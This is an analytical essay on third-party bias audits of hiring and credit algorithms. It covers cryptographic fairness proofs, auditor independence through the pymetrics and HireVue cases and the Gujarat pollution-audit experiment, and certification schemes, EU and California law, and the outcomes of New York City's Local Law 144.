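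*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes how a provider can prove that the gap between two groups in its model's decisions is within a limit. The provider first proves this for its committed model on its own dataset. Each customer who later gets a decision sends the rater a coded receipt, which hides the decision's details but would expose any later change to them. At the audit, the provider proves that the gap across all its decisions was within the limit. The rater then picks a random sample of decisions, and the provider must prove that each one matches its receipt and came from the committed model.

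If cheating changed the measured gap by ε, and the rater checks ν decisions from each group, the provider escapes detection with a probability of at most

(1 − ε/2)^ν.

For a change of one percentage point and 3,800 decisions from each group, the probability is 0.995³⁸⁰⁰, or about five in a billion. With 1,000 decisions from each group, it is about 0.7%. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of customers, so large providers benefit most.

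| System | What it proves | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | That small differences and protected attributes don't change one person's result | 1.17 minutes and 43.5 kilobytes per certificate on German credit data | Two hidden layers, of 8 and 2 units |
| OATH | That the gap between two groups is within a limit | About 0.2 seconds per decision, plus 83 minutes to audit 7,600 decisions from a simple model | 42.5 million parameters (estimated cost of 9.7 seconds per decision) |
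| FairZK | A fairness bound calculated from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs | 343 seconds for the largest model | 47 million parameters |

The newest of the three, *FairZK* (2025), saves time by not running the model on individual records. Even so, its largest model is about 500 times smaller than the language model that Zhang and Chu tested. These proofs are therefore realistic for models that score loan applications from a table of figures, but none of the three systems has been shown to handle a large language model.

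OATH also has a legal problem in the United States. Its first step lets the provider set a separate cut-off score for each group to bring the gap within the limit, but American employers may not legally use different cut-offs by race or sex.

### Why a proof cannot show that the data are representative

A proof shows that the provider did a calculation correctly on certain data. Suppose it proves a gap of 2 percentage points on 10,000 applications for office jobs, and a supermarket then uses the tool to hire shop-floor staff. The proof is still valid, but the supermarket can't infer from it what gap to expect among its own applicants. Checking the proof won't reveal the mismatch, because nothing in the 10,000 records shows who will apply next.

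The rater could supply the data instead. Franzese and colleagues point out that this takes time and money, and that a dishonest rater could also choose skewed data. It also helps only if the provider hasn't seen the data beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine cryptographic certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, because a model that passes on known audit data may behave quite differently on fresh data. The paper proposes using test data independent of both the model and its training data, which a rater needs with or without cryptography.

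OATH's audit of real decisions avoids part of the problem because its final check uses real applicants. It assumes that neither the provider nor the rater invents customers, and that customers describe themselves truthfully. Even a correct proof of equal true positive rates could mislead if the labels that record who was qualified are biased.

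## Choosing and supervising the rater

A provider that can't game the test can still look for a lenient rater. Credit ratings show the danger. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedents in other industries of auditors being compromised because the companies they audited selected, paid or employed them.

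### What independence requires

A provider that chooses its own rater can ask several firms what they would test, hire the least demanding one and replace it if the result is bad. It can also decide not to hire a rater at all. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit firm ORCAA, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear discovering a problem the company can't fix.

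Paying the rater in full before it delivers its findings stops the client from withholding the money after a bad result, but it doesn't remove the rater's hope of repeat business. If a rating costs £30,000 a year and clients usually stay for five years, a rater that has been paid for the first year still has £120,000 to lose over the next four.

Consulting work adds to the pressure, and a rater that helped design a bias check shouldn't later grade it. Under New York City's rules, an auditor who helped develop a hiring tool doesn't count as independent.

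Who controls the scope matters as much as money, because a provider can steer the result by choosing what the rater examines. A rater that needs the client's permission to publish also can't warn anyone about a bad result. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down clients who demanded to review audits before publication. That seems too strict to me as a general rule, since a provider can fairly ask to check for trade secrets and factual errors, as long as the rater has the final word.

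Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends similar conditions: the auditor is paid before delivering the results, has no other financial relationship with the client, keeps its test methods from the client, and is free to publish, with narrow exceptions agreed in advance. Two audits of hiring software show how much these terms can matter.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold employers a screening test made up of twelve computer games. For each job, it trained a model on how the employer's best performers played, typically 50 to 100 people, and the model recommended applicants who played in a similar way. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before release. A team from Northeastern University checked that promise in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published the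 results the following year.

The auditors received internal documents, the code from seven customer projects and the data from one of them. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use sex or race as an input. They then posed as a dishonest employer and fed in corrupted training data to try to get a biased model past the check, but never succeeded. They also found that some groups had more missing game data than others, but that how pymetrics filled the gaps made no real difference to compliance.

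One weakness was that the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias check and releasing a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

pymetrics passed, but on a narrow question. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to challenge the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had been interested in combined groups, but feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't require. The auditors also left aside whether the games predict job performance, which they lacked the expertise to judge. They couldn't directly check whether the people in pymetrics' test data resembled each job's real applicants. And although most of the projects were a random sample,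 pymetrics drew it.

The payment was arranged with unusual care. pymetrics paid a grant to the university rather than fees to the auditors, and paid all of it before seeing the findings. The team kept its tests secret and could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has put the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report online. He had to promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors, which protects the company's secrets, but promising not to work for pymetrics itself would have done more for his independence.

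The published paper has eight authors, four of whom were pymetrics employees. The paper states that these four contributed to the background, design and discussion of the manuscript but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers who want only the auditors' words can use the earlier report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

### HireVue's audit and the press release

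HireVue sells video interviews and game-based tests. In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked them. In the case ORCAA studied, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit process "an extended conversation". In auditing HireVue, ORCAA read the company's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then agreed with HireVue on which concerns were most pressing and listed steps to address them. HireVue ran the statistical bias tests itself. Brookings points out that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's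 data or directly evaluate its models.

The conversations still revealed a disparity that a table of impact ratios might not have shown. About 5% of videos contained too little to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers, and the share differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA doesn't report how the change affected the candidates' chances of an interview.

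ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It said it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the fixes without checking them. It also warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and that it had not covered the custom assessments HireVue builds for individual employers.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". Brookings judged that HireVue had misrepresented the audit. HireVue replied in The Markup that the release had named the specific scenario and that the report was public. It added that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that together they had picked one similar to the assessments most candidates take. That may be true, but "representative" still conflicts with the report's own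 caveat. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, the report wasn't freely available either, because readers first had to sign a legal agreement.

Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Arthur sold bias monitoring, accused HireVue of undermining the whole field by turning the analysis into marketing. O'Neil, the auditor, told The Markup she could not comment on the audit, so she could not publicly discuss how HireVue had quoted her. A rater's contract should give the rater the right to correct the client's account of its findings.

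| | pymetrics | HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the code enforce the four-fifths rule? | What could go wrong, and for whom? |
| Evidence | Code, data, documents and a live demonstration | Documents and interviews |
| Who ran the bias tests | pymetrics, then the auditors | HireVue |
| Who picked the cases | pymetrics, mostly at random | HireVue, with advice from ORCAA |
| Access to the report | Open | After signing an agreement |
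| Later relationship | None announced in the paper | HireVue announced further work with ORCAA |

Brookings observes that academics with other income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on audit fees did the less thorough one. Two cases can't show that money made the difference, especially since the teams set out to answer different questions. An experiment outside AI gives better evidence about the effect of money.

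### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid auditors less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors sometimes didn't take them.

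Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose plants at random for the new system, 233 of them according to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*, and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
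3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

The agency also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors' reports on these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit 29% of the time, with many of them only just within it. Under the new system the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

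The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

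### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is probably that an AI rater's qualifications can't make up for a bad incentive. Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and penalties for lying, but more than a quarter of their reports were still false.

Random re-checks should work well for bias ratings, at least where the provider has stored the data and the tested version of the system, because a second rater could then rerun the test without recruiting new applicants. If the second rater re-checked a random 20% of all ratings, a rater that had falsified five ratings would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten false ratings, the chance would be 89%.

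A supervisor could also check whether many published impact ratios fall just above 0.80 and few just below, the kind of pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. Such a cluster may mean that some ratios are false. But a provider that discards models until one passes, as pymetrics did, would produce the same cluster with accurate ratios, so the pattern is a reason to re-check the ratios but doesn't prove cheating.

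Bias ratings differ from pollution checks in other ways too. A pollution reading has a right answer, whereas two honest raters may reach opposite verdicts because one compares selection rates and the other true positive rates. A re-check is fair only if it uses the same measure, groups and data as the original rating. Random assignment also requires enough competent raters, and a provider may object to opening its code to a firm that works for its rivals.

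The most important difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, whereas a provider in a voluntary rating scheme can leave if it is assigned a strict rater. A regulator or a group of large buyers would have to make providers accept the arrangement. They would also have to act on bad ratings, since the Gujarat plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to use the more reliable reports.

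### What accreditation and certificates cover

Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked a certifier's competence and independence. In the UK, for example, the national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses the certifiers that assess companies. Accreditation helps buyers who can't judge a certifier themselves, but only for the kind of work it covers.

| Scheme | What it applies to | What it indicates |
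|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | The organisation has policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that meet the standard |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier meets requirements for auditing AI management systems |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, for products | An AI product | An assessor has examined it against criteria on transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias |
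| IEEE CertifAIEd, for professionals | A person | The person has been through training and an examination in assessing AI systems |

The first two standards come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the certification programme comes from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, to decide whether a firm is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 isn't a certificate for AI providers, and it doesn't test whether a firm can measure the bias of a hiring tool.

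An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence only that someone at the company is responsible for dealing with bias. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio. Suppose a provider's written procedure requires a bias test before each release and lets managers approve any tool with an impact ratio above 0.6. If an auditor confirms that staff follow the procedure, assess the risks and keep proper records, the provider could hold a valid certificate from an accredited certifier while selling a tool with a ratio of 0.65.

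The IEEE product certificate is closer to a bias rating because it covers a particular product and includes bias among its criteria. But the mark doesn't show how large any bias is, so a buyer still needs the test results.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems for employment, education and credit scoring assess their own products. They check the system against the Act's requirements, prepare the technical documentation, sign a declaration that it complies and attach the CE mark. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need it under other laws.

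The CE mark on a hiring tool is therefore the provider's own declaration, not an independent certificate. Following the planned bias standard, prEN 18283, wouldn't change that, because providers can apply it themselves. No independent body has to check the tool before it is sold, but national authorities can demand the documents and investigate, which gives providers some reason to be careful.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so until then a European buyer can't count on even a self-assessment under the Act.

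### California's two laws

SB 813 and AB 1405, which California's governor signed in September 2026, deal with who may assess AI systems, but neither sets a limit on bias.

SB 813 creates a category of designated assessors called independent verification organisations. California's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for them by 1 January 2028 (enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). A company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an assessment, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary.

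Under an earlier draft, if a certified system harmed someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers less reason to seek an assessment, but it also makes a lenient one less valuable to them.

AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must meet these conditions, among others:

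- They may not audit a system or process that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- They may not assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client within the past 12 months.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The report must list the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access or evidence.
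- They must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards. The final rules let an auditor start negotiating for a job with the client the day after the audit ends, whereas an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months.

These rules deal fairly well with consulting conflicts and bonuses for good results. But the client still chooses the auditor and provides most of the money, as in Gujarat's old system. The client also receives the report, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

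### Whether a bias audit is a "covered AI audit"

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses a company's "internal controls, processes, or systems" for its AI, where these are "necessary for compliance with state law". The definition doesn't mention bias, so whether it covers bias audits depends on those two phrases.

A firm that counts the men and women a hiring tool selected and reports an impact ratio of, say, 0.84 has examined the tool's results, not the provider's internal controls, so its work probably isn't covered. If the firm also examines how the provider tests each new model and who can block a release, as the pymetrics auditors did, it is assessing an internal process.

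Whether state law makes that process necessary depends on how broadly "necessary" is read. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have banned discrimination through automated decision systems. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) advises employers that a bias audit can help them under these rules, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Bias Rules Come With Backdoor Mandate* (2025) notes that the state did not require one. On a narrow reading, a control is necessary only if a law demands it, but on a broader one, bias controls are necessary in practice because an employer can't reliably obey a ban on discrimination without some way of detecting it.

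The earlier drafts support different readings of the definition. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that AB 1405 originally covered only audits required by state statute, which would have excluded voluntary bias audits. The legislature dropped that condition, which favours the broad reading. But a draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether an AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The legislature replaced this with the wording about internal controls, which moved the definition away from tests of the product.

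I think an audit of bias controls may be covered but a simple calculation of impact ratios is not, which would leave the cheapest kind of bias audit outside the registry. The agency could settle this by regulation before 2029.

### The UK roadmap

The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance considered certifying professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It favours building up the profession first, because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still immature. The plan includes a group of professional and standards bodies to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need, as well as guidance on what information assurers should be able to see. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

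This order makes sense, since accrediting a firm against a poor test would only make the test look respectable. But the roadmap doesn't require anyone to get a bias rating, and a code of ethics doesn't change who pays for the rating.

| Route | Who assesses a hiring tool | Is an outside bias test compulsory? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | No | Duties apply from December 2027 |
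| California SB 813 | A designated organisation, if the company wants one | No | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if the audit is covered | No | Registry due by January 2029 |
| UK roadmap | Whoever the client hires | No | Published in September 2025, with no statutory deadline |

### Objections to outside raters

The cost of a rating falls hardest on small providers. Sharing the cost is one solution, since a rating of a common version and use can serve many customers. SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse similar reports where practicable. Price competition is a less attractive solution, given that Gujarat's audits were cheap because many auditors apparently weren't doing the work.

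Providers also complain about fragmented rules. A company could need an Indian fairness score, a European bias profile and a Californian report on internal controls for the same tool. SB 813 calls for the agency to align its criteria with existing standards, but that won't produce a single measure of bias. Raters can reduce the duplication by publishing the four basic counts for each group.

There may be **too few qualified raters**. Chowdhury, who ran an audit company, estimated in 2021 that there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* still doubted that the market could supply enough credible auditors for California's employers. Demand is also growing. Illinois now requires major developers of the most advanced AI to have annual outside audits (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing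 framework for third party AI auditors*). These audits concern safety more than hiring bias, but they may draw on some of the same people. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects further audit requirements to follow California's laws.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, opposed AB 1405 as premature. It argued that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, replied that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts provide. BABL AI also supported the bill, but it sells AI audits and stands to gain if AI auditing becomes a recognised profession.

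The Chamber has a point, because appropriate standards may not exist. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But a registry can establish that an auditor invented data or audited its own work, and remove that auditor for misconduct, before anyone agrees on the best measure of bias.

False reassurance is the objection I find hardest to answer. California's auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement, and many buyers will take it for official approval. The agency must publish a statement on its own website that registration is not an endorsement, but a buyer reading the advertisement won't see it there. HireVue's press release shows how easily an audit's findings can give false reassurance too. Buyers can protect themselves by insisting that the provider give them the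 full report instead of a summary, including the section on what the auditor did not examine.

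## What happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City was the first place to make employers commission bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

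The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants at a third of the rate of white applicants complies by publishing that figure, but may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

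Whether an audit is required therefore depends on the employer as well as the software. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first gives its score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for experience and a recruiter's opinion, so it needs an audit. The second gives the recruiter's opinion 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. A rejected applicant can't see those weights.

The computer must also have worked out at least some of the inputs or weights itself. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tool with deliberately discriminatory weights is exempt if a person set them by hand. Tools that search a database of CVs or invite people to apply are exempt too, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are being considered for promotion, according to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of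 Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The job must be at a New York office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

Employers and campaigners argued over the word "substantially" while the city was writing the rules. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments from the final round. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

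### Who may audit and what they must report

The city bars anyone who helped develop the tool, distributed it or used it from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's provider, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or provider can still choose the auditor and pay its fee. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, whereas California is planning a registry.

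When there are too few past decisions to audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. Cen and Alur note that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

The required arithmetic is simple. For a typical tool, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each of 23 groups: two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two. The calculations do not cover age or disability. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the tests, but still reports problems with the reliability of the data and with the groups covered.

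The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as it explains why and publishes the group's size and selection rate. Because this limit is a percentage, it doesn't reliably separate small samples from large ones. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, easily enough for a useful estimate. In one of the rule's example audits, of 168 people, groups of four are too large to omit.

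That sample audit is for a tool that scores "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, based on 12 people, and the rule doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool. The other sample contains a mistake, because one table lists 408 Hispanic applicants but the breakdown by sex adds up to 395 and shows fewer selected. Calculating from the breakdown lowers the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

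The employer must publish these results along with the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They add that the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by tool, job advert or applicant.

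### How the audit measures scores

Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these, the auditor finds the median score, which divides the sample in half, and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The auditor then uses these shares instead of selection rates to calculate the impact ratio. If 55 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 50 in group B score above the median, the shares are 55% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73.

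An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city had originally proposed using average scores and that the switch to the median caused delays. The median is harder to manipulate in one respect. If two groups average 50 and 40 points, the ratio of their averages is 0.80, but a provider could raise it to 0.93 by adding 100 points to everyone's score. That wouldn't change anyone's ranking, so it wouldn't affect a measure based on the median.

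The main problem with the median, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) raise in *Auditing the Audits*, is that employers set their own cut-offs. If the employer in the example interviews only the 15 highest scorers, 13 from group A and 2 from group B, the selection rates are 13% and 4%, a ratio of 0.31. An audit based on the median would still report 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report the gap across the whole range of scores.

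### What pooling can hide

Employers that use the same tool can combine their records in one audit. An employer may rely on the result if it contributed its records or has never used the tool. In this example, employers X and Y pool their data.

| Data | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Selection rates, A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 | 20 of 80 | 50%, 25% | 0.50, against B |
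| Employer Y | 20 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 20%, 32% | 0.63, against A |
| Pooled | 70 of 200 | 52 of 180 | 35%, 29% | 0.83, against B |

Each employer would fall well short of the four-fifths rule on its own data, but both can publish the pooled ratio of 0.83. If a third employer that selected 4,000 of 10,000 people from each group joined the pool, the ratio would round to 1.00, even though X would still be selecting group B at half the rate of group A.

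Pooling records with other employers gives small employers enough data to test, but the city doesn't require the records to be for the same kind of job. Gerchick and colleagues also often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They think audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same underlying analyses. An employer could show its share of the data by publishing its own counts next to the pooled ones.

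### What employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues had picked the employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that hire the university's graduates. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

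The search probably missed some audits. Emails to the employers turned up two that the students hadn't found, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may not use a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

The audits contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The second result looks so different partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, an audit with 23 ratios has a 41% chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the larger collection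 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

Some audits provide very little information about the tool. About 16% of the reports in the larger collection used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the auditor must divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants.

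Most audits also omitted information that would help a reader interpret the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the job a tool was used for in 62% of audits, or the date of first use in 86%. The law requires the date but not the job. The law also sets no pass mark, but one auditor declared tools to have "passed" its own standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most of the people assessed. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

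### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked poorly.

Getting data was a common problem. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the provider often holds the records, and some providers resisted sharing them. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Auditors also reported that some audits still inferred race or sex from names, which the city forbids. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

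The auditors disagreed about independence. Some thought they could audit a client and also advise it on fixing problems, while others thought giving advice disqualified them. Many were auditing companies they already worked with. Some interviewees said employers' own staff had done a few early audits, on the grounds that another department counted as independent, although the rule explicitly excludes anyone who works for the employer.

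These interviews are good evidence of the problems auditors face but not of how common each one is. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a law that requires more auditing.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

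The city relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the test calls that state auditors made to its 311 helpline never reached the right department. The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. State auditors checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these may not be actual violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

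It is hard for applicants to complain because the city asks them for the tool's name and type, which they may not know if the employer never sent the required notice.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It also has more money and staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

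Additional staff can check published audits and follow up on complaints. But an employer that has decided its tool is exempt publishes no audit to check, so demonstrations of the tools could help more than further website reviews. Inspectors would need to see both how the software produces a score and how much weight recruiters give it.

### Why so few audits appeared

**Many employers may simply be outside the law.** Of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues compare the roughly 2% of Fortune 500 companies that have a published audit with the more than 98% that, by an industry estimate, use software to track applicants. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because software that only stores applications doesn't need an audit. Nobody knows how many New York employers use a tool that needs one.

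**Employers also have wide discretion.** Those 23 replies don't show whether the employers had no such tool or had one and interpreted "substantially" in their favour. One company posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit.

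**Publishing a poor result carries legal risk.** A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could far exceed the city's fines. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a published audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

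If employers hold back bad results, the published audits will make hiring tools look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only 2 of the 50 with poor results do, 91% of the published audits will look good. The real effect seems weaker than this, since 53% of the audits in the larger collection contain a low ratio. Many employers evidently publish such audits anyway, perhaps because they can explain away a low ratio for a very small group.

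**Weak enforcement made all of this easier.** Even an employer that saw a 1% chance of being fined the maximum for a full year would face an expected cost of only about $5,500. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed. The scope of the law probably matters most, because an employer that can plausibly call its tool exempt has little to fear from inspectors and no need to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover the second employer in the earlier example, which gives the score a weight of 30%. The city could also require every employer with such a tool to register it. Researchers could then calculate what share had published an audit.

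Publishing a low ratio may be less legally risky now than when these studies were done, because the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact cases. The larger collection ends in November 2024, too early to show whether employers have become more willing to publish.

### What the law achieved

One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems, which had helped ordinary staff take part in decisions about them. The audits also corrected some clients' belief that a tool couldn't be biased if nobody collected data on race or sex. These benefits are plausible, although there is no comparison group and the people reporting them sell audits and related advice.

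The law also created a public record by requiring employers to publish their audits. Without it, researchers could not have discovered that auditors were using random scores or calculating impossible ratios. A central collection would have made the research much easier. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit audits to the city in a standard format and keep the old ones online.

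Applicants seem to have gained less. The students were trained and knew what to look for, but they often failed to find an audit or notice within half an hour. None of the audits they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

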